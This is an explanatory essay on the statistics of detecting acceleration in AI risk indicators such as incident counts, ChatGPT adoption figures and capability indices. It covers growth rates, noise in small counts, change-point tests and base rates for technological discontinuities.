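# Detecting Acceleration Rather Than Levels in AI Risk Indicators

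## Level, growth rate and acceleration

An AI risk indicator is a number that people track over time to judge how much harm artificial intelligence does or could do. Most indicators fall into four groups. Incident counts record harmful events in which an AI system played a part. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, compile their counts from news reports. Misuse reports cover intentional harm, such as cyberattacks, deepfake scams and fraud with cloned voices. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) notes that misuse is harder to count because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Capability scores are results on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. Adoption figures give the number of people or firms that use AI, which indicates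 the opportunity for both harm and benefit.

Public discussion of these series usually focuses on their current values, such as the number of incidents this year or users this week. The rate at which a value changes, or a change in that rate, is sometimes more informative.

### Definitions

Suppose a database records 100, 150, 210 and 280 incidents in four consecutive years. The *level* is the value at a given time, such as 280 in the fourth year. The *slope* is the change per unit of time on whatever scale the analyst plots. On a linear scale, the slope is 50, then 60, then 70 incidents a year.

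The *growth rate* is the change in the natural logarithm of the series per unit of time. From the first year to the second it is ln(150/100), or 0.41 a year, and it then falls to 0.34 and 0.29. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the growth rate is the slope. A series with a constant growth rate grows exponentially, and its *doubling time* is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. The count would double in 1.7 years at a growth rate of 0.41 a year, and in 2.4 years at 0.29.

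*Acceleration* is a rise in the slope over time. The slope of this series rises every year on a linear scale but falls every year on a logarithmic one, so the incidents are accelerating on the first scale and decelerating on the second. A claim that incidents are accelerating is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale. A series that doubles annually, such as 100, 200, 400, 800, accelerates on a linear scale but has a constant slope on a logarithmic one.

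If *y* is the level and *g* is its growth rate, then the acceleration on the linear scale, divided by *y*, equals the rate of change of *g* plus *g*². So the growth rate can fall for years while the linear curve still bends upward, provided that *g* falls more slowly than *g*² per year.

### One series, two answers

The weekly audience of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is a real example. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reported two figures from OpenAI's chief executive: 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion for late September 2026. The arithmetic below uses November 2023, when OpenAI held its first developer conference, as the date of the earliest figure.

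| Period | Weekly users | Users added per year | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to October 2025 | 100 million to 800 million | 365 million | 1.09 | 8 months |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 410 million | 0.41 | 20 months |

The number of users added per year rose by about an eighth, while the growth rate fell by more than half. The identity shows how both can happen. Between the midpoints of the two periods, the growth rate dropped by about 0.46 per year. This was less than the square of its average value, about 0.56, so the linear curve still bent slightly upward.

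The right scale depends on the question. Staffing a help line for distressed users requires knowing how many more people arrive each month, which is a change on a linear scale. Estimating how soon today's problem will double requires the growth rate. A claim of acceleration is ambiguous when the scale isn't stated. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) has a section headed "ChatGPT adoption accelerated across regions". The chart under it plots users in each region relative to July 2023, and the text describes sharp growth, which could be accelerating, decelerating or neither.

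The result also depends on the dates chosen. According to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. If the last year is split at that point, ChatGPT added users at a pace of roughly 250 million a year before it and 510 million a year after it, and the growth rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Adoption therefore accelerated on both scales within that year, although the growth rate was still less than half of what it had been up to 2025.

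### Scores without a natural unit

Users and incidents come in natural units, so one more user is the same increase anywhere on the axis, but capability scores have no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model *m* a capability C*ₘ* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D*ᵦ*, and assume that the score is σ(α*ᵦ*(C*ₘ* − D*ᵦ*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and α*ᵦ* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They then fit these values to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted scores don't change if every capability and difficulty increases by the same amount, or if all of them are stretched and the α's shrunk to match. Ho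 and colleagues therefore have to set the zero and the unit by convention, and they use a benchmark called WinoGrande for both.

Growth rates are meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is about two-thirds higher, but moving the zero would change that fraction. Acceleration is more robust, because shifting or stretching the axis doesn't change the ratio of this year's slope to last year's.

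A nonlinear change of scale can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number, C, predicts a model's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. The fitted relation is time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58). They also found that the frontier, meaning the best score that any model has reached by a given date, rose by about 0.55 units of C a year, which is a straight line when plotted in units of C. When the same results are converted to time horizons with the formula, the time horizon doubles about every four months, so the line curves upward on a linear axis of hours.

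Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes from this that no existing measure can show that AI in general is speeding up. That would require a scale on which an extra unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of warming. Benchmarks and indices can rank models, but the spacing between models comes from the modeler's assumptions (in the case of the ECI, from the assumed S-curve). Time horizons have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every minute stood for the same amount of capability, this single version update would have been a larger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

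Ho and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that progress can be measured in familiar gaps, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that many uses of the index do not need an interpretable unit. A familiar gap makes the unit easier to understand, but it does not resolve the objection, because it does not show that an equal distance higher up the axis is an equal improvement.

A better reply sets aside capability in general and looks at the date of the change. Suppose the index rises by 0.3 units a year until some day in March and by 0.6 units a year from then on. If the index is converted to time horizons, or to any other smooth axis that keeps the models in the same order, the slope still doubles abruptly in March, because the conversion multiplies the slopes just before and just after that day by the same number. Since a sharp bend, unlike gradual curvature, does not depend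 on the axis, an analyst who finds one has found a change in something, whatever a unit of the index may be worth.

The reply fails if the axis itself changes abruptly at some point, for instance where models exhaust an easy set of tasks and move on to a harder set whose scores respond more strongly to the same improvement. It also doesn't help with a speed-up that spreads over several years. In those cases it seems best to name the quantity and the scale and limit the claim to them. Lewis takes a similar position, preferring concrete indicators such as incidents and insurance premiums. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also favors milestones and data on use and economic impact, while granting that such data lag and are harder to collect.

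### What cancels

Concrete indicators have a different weakness, which is that much of what happens never enters the record. This is where the main argument for watching rates comes in. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors that a raw incident count runs together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. As a formula,

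N = r × E × h

where N is the recorded count, r the reporting rate (the share of real events that end up in the record), E the exposure (how much opportunity for harm there was, such as conversations held or miles driven) and h the harm per unit of exposure. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln N = ln r + ln E + ln h, and the growth rate of the count is then the sum of three growth rates:

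g(N) = g(r) + g(E) + g(h)

Nobody knows r for AI incidents. It could be 5 percent or 0.05 percent, so the level of the count is useless as an estimate of total harm. But if r stays constant, g(r) is zero and the count grows at the same rate as the true number of incidents. Suppose the true number rises from 2,000 to 3,000. A database that records 5 percent of incidents will show 100 and then 150, and one that records 20 percent will show 400 and then 600. The growth rate is 0.41 in both databases and in the true numbers.

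Suppose instead that reporting improves steadily, so that r grows by 10 percent every year. Then g(r) is about 0.10, and the recorded growth rate is 0.51 when the true rate is 0.41. This error is the same every year, so if true growth rises from 0.41 to 0.61, recorded growth rises from 0.51 to 0.71, and the acceleration on the logarithmic scale is exactly right. A change in how fast reporting improves would still distort the measured acceleration, for example if a scandal sends journalists looking for similar cases or a law makes reporting compulsory. A steady rise in r also has to end at some point, because a database cannot record more events than occur, and when r flattens the count will seem to decelerate.

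Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) drew attention to a footnote about ChatGPT's user figures in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The method it describes can count a person more than once if they have several accounts or visit from several devices without logging in. If this inflates every figure by the same percentage, the level is wrong but the growth rate is unaffected. If OpenAI began to include visitors without accounts between two announcements, the growth rate for that interval is wrong too. According to Radar Digital, it is unclear when OpenAI began to include them.

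Exposure does not cancel in this way, and it should not. A growing count may mean that AI systems are becoming more harmful or only that more people use them. To tell which, an analyst has to subtract the growth of exposure from the growth of the count. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which Americans bring suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a chatbot. They estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. In logarithms, the change is 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59.

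These estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's published rates to every other chatbot, and the researchers' own simulation gave only 59 percent weight to the reading that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same two years, from 2 to 12, but they mixed individual deaths with safety tests and general warnings. Treating that rise as the growth of harm would have been far off, very probably because the reporting rate changed.

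### Lead time

There is also a practical reason to track growth rates as well as levels, and it would apply even to a perfect record. Two hypothetical countries have the same level, 100 incidents a month, and investigators in each can handle 1,600. The count doubles every four months in the first country and every twelve in the second. The limit is four doublings away in both, so the first reaches it in 16 months and the second in 48. If hiring and training more investigators takes 18 months, the first country is already two months late, while the second can wait two and a half years before it decides.

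For the same reason, no single level works as an alarm. An alarm that leaves 18 months for a response would have to go off at about 70 incidents a month if the count doubles every four months, and at about 570 if it doubles every twelve.

Exponential growth may not last. If ChatGPT had kept growing at its 2023 to 2025 rate, it would have had about 2.3 billion weekly users by late September 2026, nearly twice the actual number. A doubling time gives the right lead time only while growth continues at the same rate, which is a reason to track changes in the growth rate as well as the rate itself.

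Growth rates are noisier than levels, and accelerations are noisier still. A level takes one reading, a growth rate two and an acceleration three. Each subtraction removes some of the bias that the readings share but adds together the errors that they don't share. For example, ChatGPT's "more than 800 million" users in October 2025 might have been 840 million. The level would then be off by only 5 percent, but the number of users added by late February would fall from 100 million to 60 million, and the apparent speed-up after February, in users added per year, would rise from twofold to more than threefold.

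## How noise and small counts hide a change of pace

A recorded value usually differs from the true one by a random error. The typical size of that error is its standard deviation, *s*, and its variance is *s*². If the errors of different readings are independent, their variances add up whether the errors are added or subtracted, so subtracting one reading from another increases the noise. Multiplying an error by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number.

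### Noise in differences

The change between two readings, x₂ − x₁, has a variance of *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*². The change in that change is x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, with a variance of *s*² + 4*s*² + *s*² = 6*s*². One more subtraction gives x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁, with a variance of (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)*s*² = 20*s*². *Noise-resilient penalty operators based on statistical differentiation schemes* (2026) gives the general rule of summing the squares of these coefficients and notes that the result depends strongly on the number of subtractions.

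A second difference is one first difference minus another, and its variance is 6*s*². The two first differences contribute 2*s*² each, and the other 2*s*² arises because both use the middle reading, x₂. If x₂ is too high, the first change looks too large and the next one too small, so a single bad reading looks like a slowdown.

Shorter intervals between readings also make estimates of growth and acceleration noisier. *What is a Relevant Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Numerical Differentiation?* (2025) gives the noise as √2·*s*/*d* in the slope and √6·*s*/*d*² in the acceleration, where *s* is the typical error in a reading and *d* is the time between readings. Suppose the logarithm of a series has random errors of 0.05, or about 5 percent of the level. Yearly readings then give a typical error of 0.07 a year in the growth rate and 0.12 in the acceleration. With monthly readings, the errors are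 0.85 and 17.6 in the same yearly units, so a growth rate of 0.4 would be too small to detect from any single month-to-month change.

### How long to wait

Fitting a line or curve through all the readings works much better than subtracting neighboring ones. For *n* evenly spaced readings, the fitted slope has a variance of about 12*s*²/(*n*³*d*²), as *The Omega Counter, a Frequency Counter Based on the Linear Regression* (2015) derives for instruments that measure frequencies. For a fitted parabola, the acceleration has a variance of about 720*s*²/(*n*⁵*d*⁴), which follows from a general formula for polynomials in *Analytic Study of Grid Star and Reference Star Selection*, a paper about a space telescope. The same formula gives a variance of 100,800*s*²/(*n*⁷*d*⁶) for the third derivative, the rate at which the acceleration changes.

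Long records are very valuable because of the powers of *n*. Doubling a record's length at the same spacing divides the typical error of the slope by 2.8 and that of the acceleration by 5.7. Taking twice as many readings within the same period divides both errors by only 1.4.

The table shows the standard error, meaning the typical error of an estimate, for monthly readings of a logarithm with *s* = 0.15.

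| Months of data | Growth rate (per year) | Acceleration (per year²) | Third derivative (per year³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 14 |
| 24 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 48 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By convention, analysts accept an effect as real if the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero, which happens by chance one time in twenty when there is no true effect. A true effect of two standard errors passes this test only half the time. Here, "detectable" means large enough to pass four times out of five, which takes a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors.

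A steady growth rate of 0.4 a year is then detectable after about 12 months. If the growth rate instead starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.2 every year, the acceleration takes about 37 months to detect. By then the growth rate is about 1.0 and the doubling time has fallen from 21 months to 8. An acceleration twice as large would still take 28 months to detect.

### A test for three counts

If incidents occur independently, the number N in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The noise can therefore be estimated from the count itself. A year in which 100 incidents are expected will typically have between 90 and 110. A small error in N changes ln N by about that error divided by N, so the variance of ln N is about N/N², or 1/N.

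Let N₁, N₂ and N₃ be the counts in three consecutive years. The growth rate changes by

A = (ln N₃ − ln N₂) − (ln N₂ − ln N₁) = ln N₃ − 2 ln N₂ + ln N₁

and, because the middle term carries a factor of 2, the variance is

var(A) ≈ 1/N₁ + 4/N₂ + 1/N₃

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 and 233 for 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gives 149 for 2023 and a rise of 56.4 percent in 2024. The growth rate was therefore ln(233/149) = 0.447 from 2023 to 2024 and ln(362/233) = 0.441 from 2024 to 2025, so the change in growth rate, A, was −0.006. The variance of A is 0.0067 + 0.0172 + 0.0028 = 0.0267, and its standard error is 0.16.

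The best estimate is that growth on the logarithmic scale hardly changed, but the 95 percent range for the change runs from about −0.33 to +0.31. Any total for 2025 between about 260 and 500 would have been compatible with constant growth. To be detectable, a speed-up would have had to double the growth rate, adding about 0.45, which would have meant about 570 incidents in 2025. The three counts are enough to rule out a change that large, but not to distinguish steady growth from, for example, a rise from 0.45 to 0.60.

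The standard error also leaves out later revisions to the database. The Independent reported 253 incidents for 2024, and TechRound reported 346 for 2025. Replacing only the 2024 figure with 253 moves A to −0.17, a shift of about one standard error. Using both alternative figures moves it to −0.22. Since the editors keep adding incidents to past years, the three totals should come from a single download.

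Detecting a change of 0.2 in the growth rate would take about 1,200 incidents a year. Counting the same incidents by month doesn't solve the problem, because it adds no incidents. Fitting a curve to the monthly counts from all three years reduces the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.11, which is useful but about the largest reduction possible with these data.

### Ten incidents a year

Risk analysts often care most about a narrow category, where the counts are far smaller. With ten incidents in each of three years, the variance of A is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the standard error is 0.77. If the third year's count doubles to 20, A is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.74, so the change can't be distinguished from noise. The third year would need about 41 incidents for the test to detect a change in growth.

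Many real categories are this small. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's incidents by type of risk, incidents at the "unacceptable" level of the EU AI Act made up 4 percent of the 2025 total, and their share has risen every year since 2022. Four percent of that year's 362 incidents is about 14, and chance alone makes any share from about 2 to 6.5 percent plausible. The yearly increases are some evidence of an upward trend, but counts this small can't show whether it is speeding up. The tracker also shows no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year.

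Classification errors distort the counts of small categories most. If the sorting process wrongly put 2 percent of the other 348 incidents into the category of 14 incidents, it would add about seven, increasing that category's count by half. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which eight language models classified ten incidents three times each. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average, while the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 69 percent of the time.

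Watching many small categories at once can also make growth appear to change when it hasn't. The tracker divides incidents into 24 subdomains. If an analyst tests each one for a change in growth, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm per test, they should expect about one false alarm per round even if nothing has changed.

### Clusters

The Poisson formula assumes independent events, but the events in incident records are not independent. *Overdispersion* means that counts vary more than they would if events were independent. If the variance is φ times the mean, every standard error in the three-period test grows by a factor of √φ.

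The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), one of its editors, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* of "very pronounced clusters" that result from the editors' own research. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search local coverage and work backward through earlier cases. At least 15 of the new incidents concern Kosovo, and six of those date from 2025, so the search also raised the total for a year that had already ended.

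A rough calculation of one such cluster's effect treats the 15 entries as a single event and the other 133 as independent. An event that adds *k* entries to the count contributes *k*² to the variance, so the variance is 133 + 15² = 358 instead of 148. That makes φ about 2.4, which raises the standard error by more than half. If the same factor held for the yearly totals, their standard error would rise from 0.16 to 0.25, and incidents would have had to more than triple in 2025 for a speed-up to be detectable. The real φ could be higher, since the other 133 entries include groups of robotaxi incidents and chatbot cases. It can't be estimated from the three yearly totals, because the test already uses all three.

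News coverage probably causes similar bursts. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. Poisson noise on a count of 326 has a standard deviation of only about 18, so the excess of 109 reflects either a real change or clustering, and the monthly total alone can't show which.

### Errors that persist

Errors can also carry over from one month to the next, which statisticians call *autocorrelation*. A scandal may keep reporters interested in AI for half a year, so one month with too many reports tends to follow another. *Metrology and 1/f noise* (2014) gives the variance of a fitted slope as a sum over all pairs of readings. Only the pairing of each reading with itself contributes if errors are independent, but pairs of neighboring readings also contribute if autocorrelation is positive.

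If the correlation between adjacent months is 0.5 and fades geometrically, the variance of a fitted trend is about three times as large, and with a correlation of 0.8 it is nine times as large. The waiting time grows by less because the variance depends on a high power of *n*. The 37 months needed to detect the acceleration in the earlier example become 46 and 57, respectively. If shocks never fade, doubling the length of the record divides the error of the acceleration by only 2.8 instead of 5.7.

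Autocorrelation is easy to overlook because it makes a chart look smoother. If the autocorrelation is 0.5, an analyst who estimates the noise from the scatter of month-to-month changes gets half the true *s*². The error of the trend corresponds to three times *s*², so the estimate is too small by a factor of six.

Sea level researchers have dealt with this problem for years. In *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise* (2014), Haigh, Wahl and colleagues artificially extended existing records to 2100 to see when an acceleration would become statistically significant. They concluded that the best way to detect it early was to understand and remove natural swings lasting from a few years to several decades. *Determining if sea level rise is accelerating* (2014) estimated that acceleration would become detectable at some noisy coastal sites in the late 2010s or early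 2020s. Most AI indicators haven't been tracked long enough for anyone to know what slow swings they contain.

### Empty months and very large events

In a category with ten incidents a year, about 43 percent of months have none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so any method that works with log counts can't use these months. Leaving them out biases the result. If the true rate falls from ten incidents a year to five, the average over the months with at least one incident falls by only 17 percent instead of 50. Adding a constant such as 0.5 to every count avoids the zeros but shrinks the changes, so a rise from 1 to 2 increases the logarithm by 0.51 instead of 0.69. Poisson regression can handle zeros because it models the logarithm of the *expected* count, which is never zero, but it can't make up for the small number of incidents.

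Counts also treat all incidents alike. In Atherton's list, one entry is a fake vet bill that scammers sent to the owners of a missing puppy, and another is an automated moderation system that wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. If the harm is added up instead, a few large events dominate the sum. Seven entries in the list have an amount of money in their titles. Six of them total about $1.4 million, and the seventh, a platform used by scam networks, is linked to $75 million.

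The formula (Σh)²/Σh², where *h* is the harm of each event, gives the number of equally large events that would have the same relative noise. For these seven entries, that number is 1.04, so the growth of total losses would depend almost entirely on the year of the largest case. Counting only incidents above some threshold of harm avoids this problem but again leaves few events to count.

Incidents can also be weighted by severity, but severity scores add errors of their own. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's trial, two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in the ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a firm estimate, but if experts disagree this much, a series weighted by severity will be noisier than a plain count.

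### The jolting hypothesis

All this makes acceleration hard to detect, and testing one hypothesis requires detecting a change in acceleration itself. *Research & Code Repository* (Orban, 2025) provides code for studying the "jolting technologies hypothesis", which holds that AI capabilities grow superexponentially, defined as increasing acceleration, or a positive third derivative. The suggested reasons are that the time between having an idea and acting on it is shrinking and that AI improvements build on one another.

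Testing for a positive third derivative doesn't match the usual meaning of "super-exponential". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls growth super-exponential if a quantity's rate of change rises more than in proportion to the quantity, which means that the growth rate itself rises. On a linear scale, the third-derivative test is too weak. Ordinary exponential growth passes it, and so does the series 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, whose third difference is always 6 although its growth rate falls from 2.08 to 0.67. On a logarithmic scale, the test is too strict. Growth is super-exponential if its rate rises by 0.2 every year, but the third derivative of the logarithm is zero.

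A positive second derivative of the logarithm is the better criterion and is easier to measure. It would show that the growth rate is rising, but not that the quantity will reach infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that growth rates can keep rising without such a singularity.

Orban used Monte Carlo simulations to test the detection of jolts. In these simulations, a computer generates many artificial series with known properties and random noise, and the analyst checks how often the method gives the right answer. Orban concluded that detection is feasible under various noise conditions, but that the hypothesis still needs testing on suitable real data. The repository includes code for applying the method to AgentBench, a benchmark for AI agents.

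The simulations show that the method can work if a series is long enough and has little enough noise, but the variances suggest that AI series are too short and too noisy. With monthly readings and *s* = 0.15, a third derivative of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale takes about 54 months to detect. If the growth rate started at 0.4 with no acceleration, it would by then have reached 2.4, a doubling time of three and a half months. Simpler tests would have found the speed-up long before. Capability records have fewer readings, because a new one arrives only when a model beats the previous best. With three readings a year and the same noise, detection takes about 66 months, which is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

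Smoothing the data first lowers the noise, but *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) explains that a longer smoothing window, while reducing the variance, increases the bias wherever the data depart from the shape the filter is designed to fit. This bias is a serious problem when looking for jolts. If a series makes a single jump and then continues at its old slope, smoothing turns the jump into a short S-shaped rise, whose third derivative is positive at the start and again at the end. An analyst could therefore mistake one unusually good model for a jolt.

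Researchers disagree even about the second derivative of AI progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described the growth in its published time horizons as exponential, and found that an S-shaped curve would put the inflection point, where the curve starts to flatten, far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed. The jump in time horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 counts against their fit, although a single pair of readings is weak evidence. Ge and colleagues want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than offer a firm forecast of their own, and the disagreement about the second derivative supports their point. It also means that we can't yet learn anything useful about the third derivative from the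 same data.

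## Testing whether a trend has bent

Fitting a parabola to a series, as in the previous section, assumes that the slope changes a little every month. Analysts often want to know instead whether the slope changed at a particular date, and if so, which one. Statisticians call such a date a *change point*. The tests in this section apply to an existing record, unlike the rules developed in disease surveillance, which raise an alarm as new data arrive.

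### Two lines instead of one

The simplest model consists of two straight lines that meet at the change point τ:

y*ₜ* = α + β*t* + δ · max(0, *t* − τ) + e*ₜ*

The slope is β up to τ and β + δ afterward, and eₜ is the random error. If y is the logarithm of a count, δ is the change in the growth rate. For a given τ, the analyst finds the α, β and δ that minimize the sum of squared errors, then divides δ by its standard error to get the t-statistic. The usual threshold for the t-statistic is 2.

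The Chow test, which dates from 1960, drops the requirement that the lines meet. The analyst fits one line to all *n* readings, and then separate lines to the readings before and after the date in question. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the statistic as

F = [(S₀ − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

where S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and k is the number of parameters in each line, here 2. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the denominator estimates the noise.

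Suppose there are 36 monthly readings, S₀ is 1.20, and S₁ and S₂ add up to 0.90. Then F is 5.3 and k·F is 10.7. If nothing had changed, k·F would exceed about 6 only one time in twenty. The break therefore looks real, provided the analyst had a reason to test that date before seeing the data.

### The price of choosing the date

Analysts usually pick a date because the chart seems to bend there. But noise makes almost any series seem to bend somewhere, and the date where it seems to bend most is the most misleading one to test. In 1960, Quandt proposed calculating F for every possible date and using the largest value as the test statistic. The critical value then has to allow for the search. Donald Andrews worked out how large the largest F tends to be when nothing has changed, and *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives improved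 values from 100,000 simulations. The table shows the values that the largest k·F exceeds one time in twenty by chance alone.

| Parameters that may change | Date fixed in advance | Search over the middle 70% of the series | Search over the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.11 |
| Two | 5.99 | 11.72 | 12.17 |

The 10.7 in the example is high enough to be significant if the break date was fixed in advance, but not if it was found by searching. For a single parameter, searching the middle 70 percent of the series raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.95. An analyst who searches but still uses 1.96 will find a break in roughly a third of the series that have none. After a search, a real change must be about 35 percent larger to be detectable, or the series must have about 1.8 times as many readings.

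Testing only one date doesn't avoid this problem if the analyst chose that date by looking at the chart. A date counts as fixed in advance only if it was chosen for a reason independent of the series, such as a reporting law taking effect that day.

Andrews's values also assume a long series and explanatory variables without a trend. Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012) shows that the first assumption can matter, using a model of US economic growth with seven parameters and about 200 quarterly readings. Standard theory gave a probability of 0.008 that chance would produce so large a statistic. When Hansen simulated the test on artificial data without a break, the probability was 0.106, too high to count as evidence of a break. Most AI series have far fewer than 200 readings, so analysts should simulate the threshold for their own series.

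Recent changes are the hardest to find. A search over the middle 70 percent of a 36-month series skips the last five months, because a line fitted to so few readings is unreliable. Hansen warns that the test has little power to detect breaks near the end of a series, although those breaks matter most for forecasting.

Even a clear break can have an uncertain date. The swings in US growth became much smaller in the 1980s, and Hansen's best estimate for the change is the third quarter of 1983. One standard method gives a 90 percent range of only half a year around that date. Another gives a range from late 1980 to late 1993, and its inventors argue that the first method's ranges are too narrow when breaks are small or moderate.

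### Several breaks

A series may bend more than once. Binary segmentation finds the best single break, splits the series there and repeats the test on each part. It's fast, but it can miss a temporary surge, because no single break describes a rise followed by an equal fall. The alternative is to choose all the break dates together. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents an algorithm that finds the best set of dates without trying every combination. The number of calculations grows with the square of the series length, however many breaks there are.

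Adding breaks always improves the fit, so something has to limit their number. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, minimize

C₁ + C₂ + … + C*ₘ₊₁* + λm

where *m* is the number of change points, each C measures how badly a line or other model fits one segment, and λ is a penalty for each change point. Their algorithm, PELT, works through the series from left to right. Let Q(s) be the lowest total cost for the first *s* readings. To find it, PELT tries each earlier reading *t* as the last change point, adding the cost of the segment from *t* to *s* and one penalty to Q(t). If Q(t) plus the cost of that segment is already at least Q(s), then a change point at *s* will always do as well as one at *t*, so PELT never considers *t* again. This pruning saves time without changing the answer.

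For three years of monthly data, the choice of penalty matters, but computing speed hardly does. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), the penalty λ is *p* ln *n*, where *p* is the number of parameters that each change point adds and *n* is the number of readings. A bend in a joined line adds two parameters, the new slope and the date of the bend. With 36 readings, the penalty is therefore 2 × 3.58 = 7.2, so a bend has to reduce minus twice the log-likelihood by more than 7.2. Using two unjoined lines adds a third parameter and raises the penalty to 10.8.

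An older rule, the Akaike Information Criterion, sets λ at 2*p*, which is 4 for two parameters. That's barely above the 3.84 threshold for a break date fixed in advance, so the rule corrects for almost none of the effect of searching for the date. BIC is stricter, but in a short series it can still accept breaks that a proper 5 percent test would reject.

The software company Estima notes that the Bai–Perron method can't handle a trend whose slope changes while the line stays joined. An analyst who uses it on such a trend also has to let the line jump where the slope changes.

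### Jumps, bends and curves

A series can depart from a straight line in at least three ways. It can jump and then resume its old slope, bend at a particular date and keep the new slope, or curve steadily throughout. These patterns lead to very different forecasts, but a short record may not be enough to tell them apart.

If a steady trend makes one jump just before the tenth of 12 monthly readings, a model with a bend after the eighth month and no jump accounts for 69 percent of the squared error that a single straight line leaves. Random errors half as large as the jump are enough to hide the remaining error. Six months after the last reading, the series is above its old trend by the size of the jump, but the bend model predicts a gap three times as large. A few more months of data will therefore usually show whether the trend jumped or bent.

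Telling a bend from a curve is even harder. Two straight lines that meet in the middle of a series can fit a parabola with one-sixteenth of the squared error that a single straight line leaves. Telling the parabola from the bend therefore takes about 16 times as many readings over the same period as telling it from a straight line.

The best evidence on how often technologies jump comes from the research group AI Impacts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and measures each jump by how many years early it arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated 2020) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

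Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that clearly stood out from the earlier trend. Grace counts another five events with clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. On the project's main page, 32 percent of the 38 trends listed have at least one clear jump of more than a century. The team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is best read as an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate tally of 50 technologies, found a big jump in 12, or 24 percent, though it used a looser definition.

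The odds are much lower for a single new record, since on average only 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend were large, clear jumps. But a century of progress is a very high bar for a fast-moving field. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, didn't amount to even a ten-year jump when AI Impacts compared it with the two previous years of competition results. The study therefore gives little evidence of how often AI makes jumps worth six months or a year, the sizes that analysts now argue about.

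An apparent series of jumps can be smooth curvature that the baseline leaves out. Against a straight-line or exponential baseline, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped by more than ten years' progress 11 times on one measure and six times on another. There were no such jumps against a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

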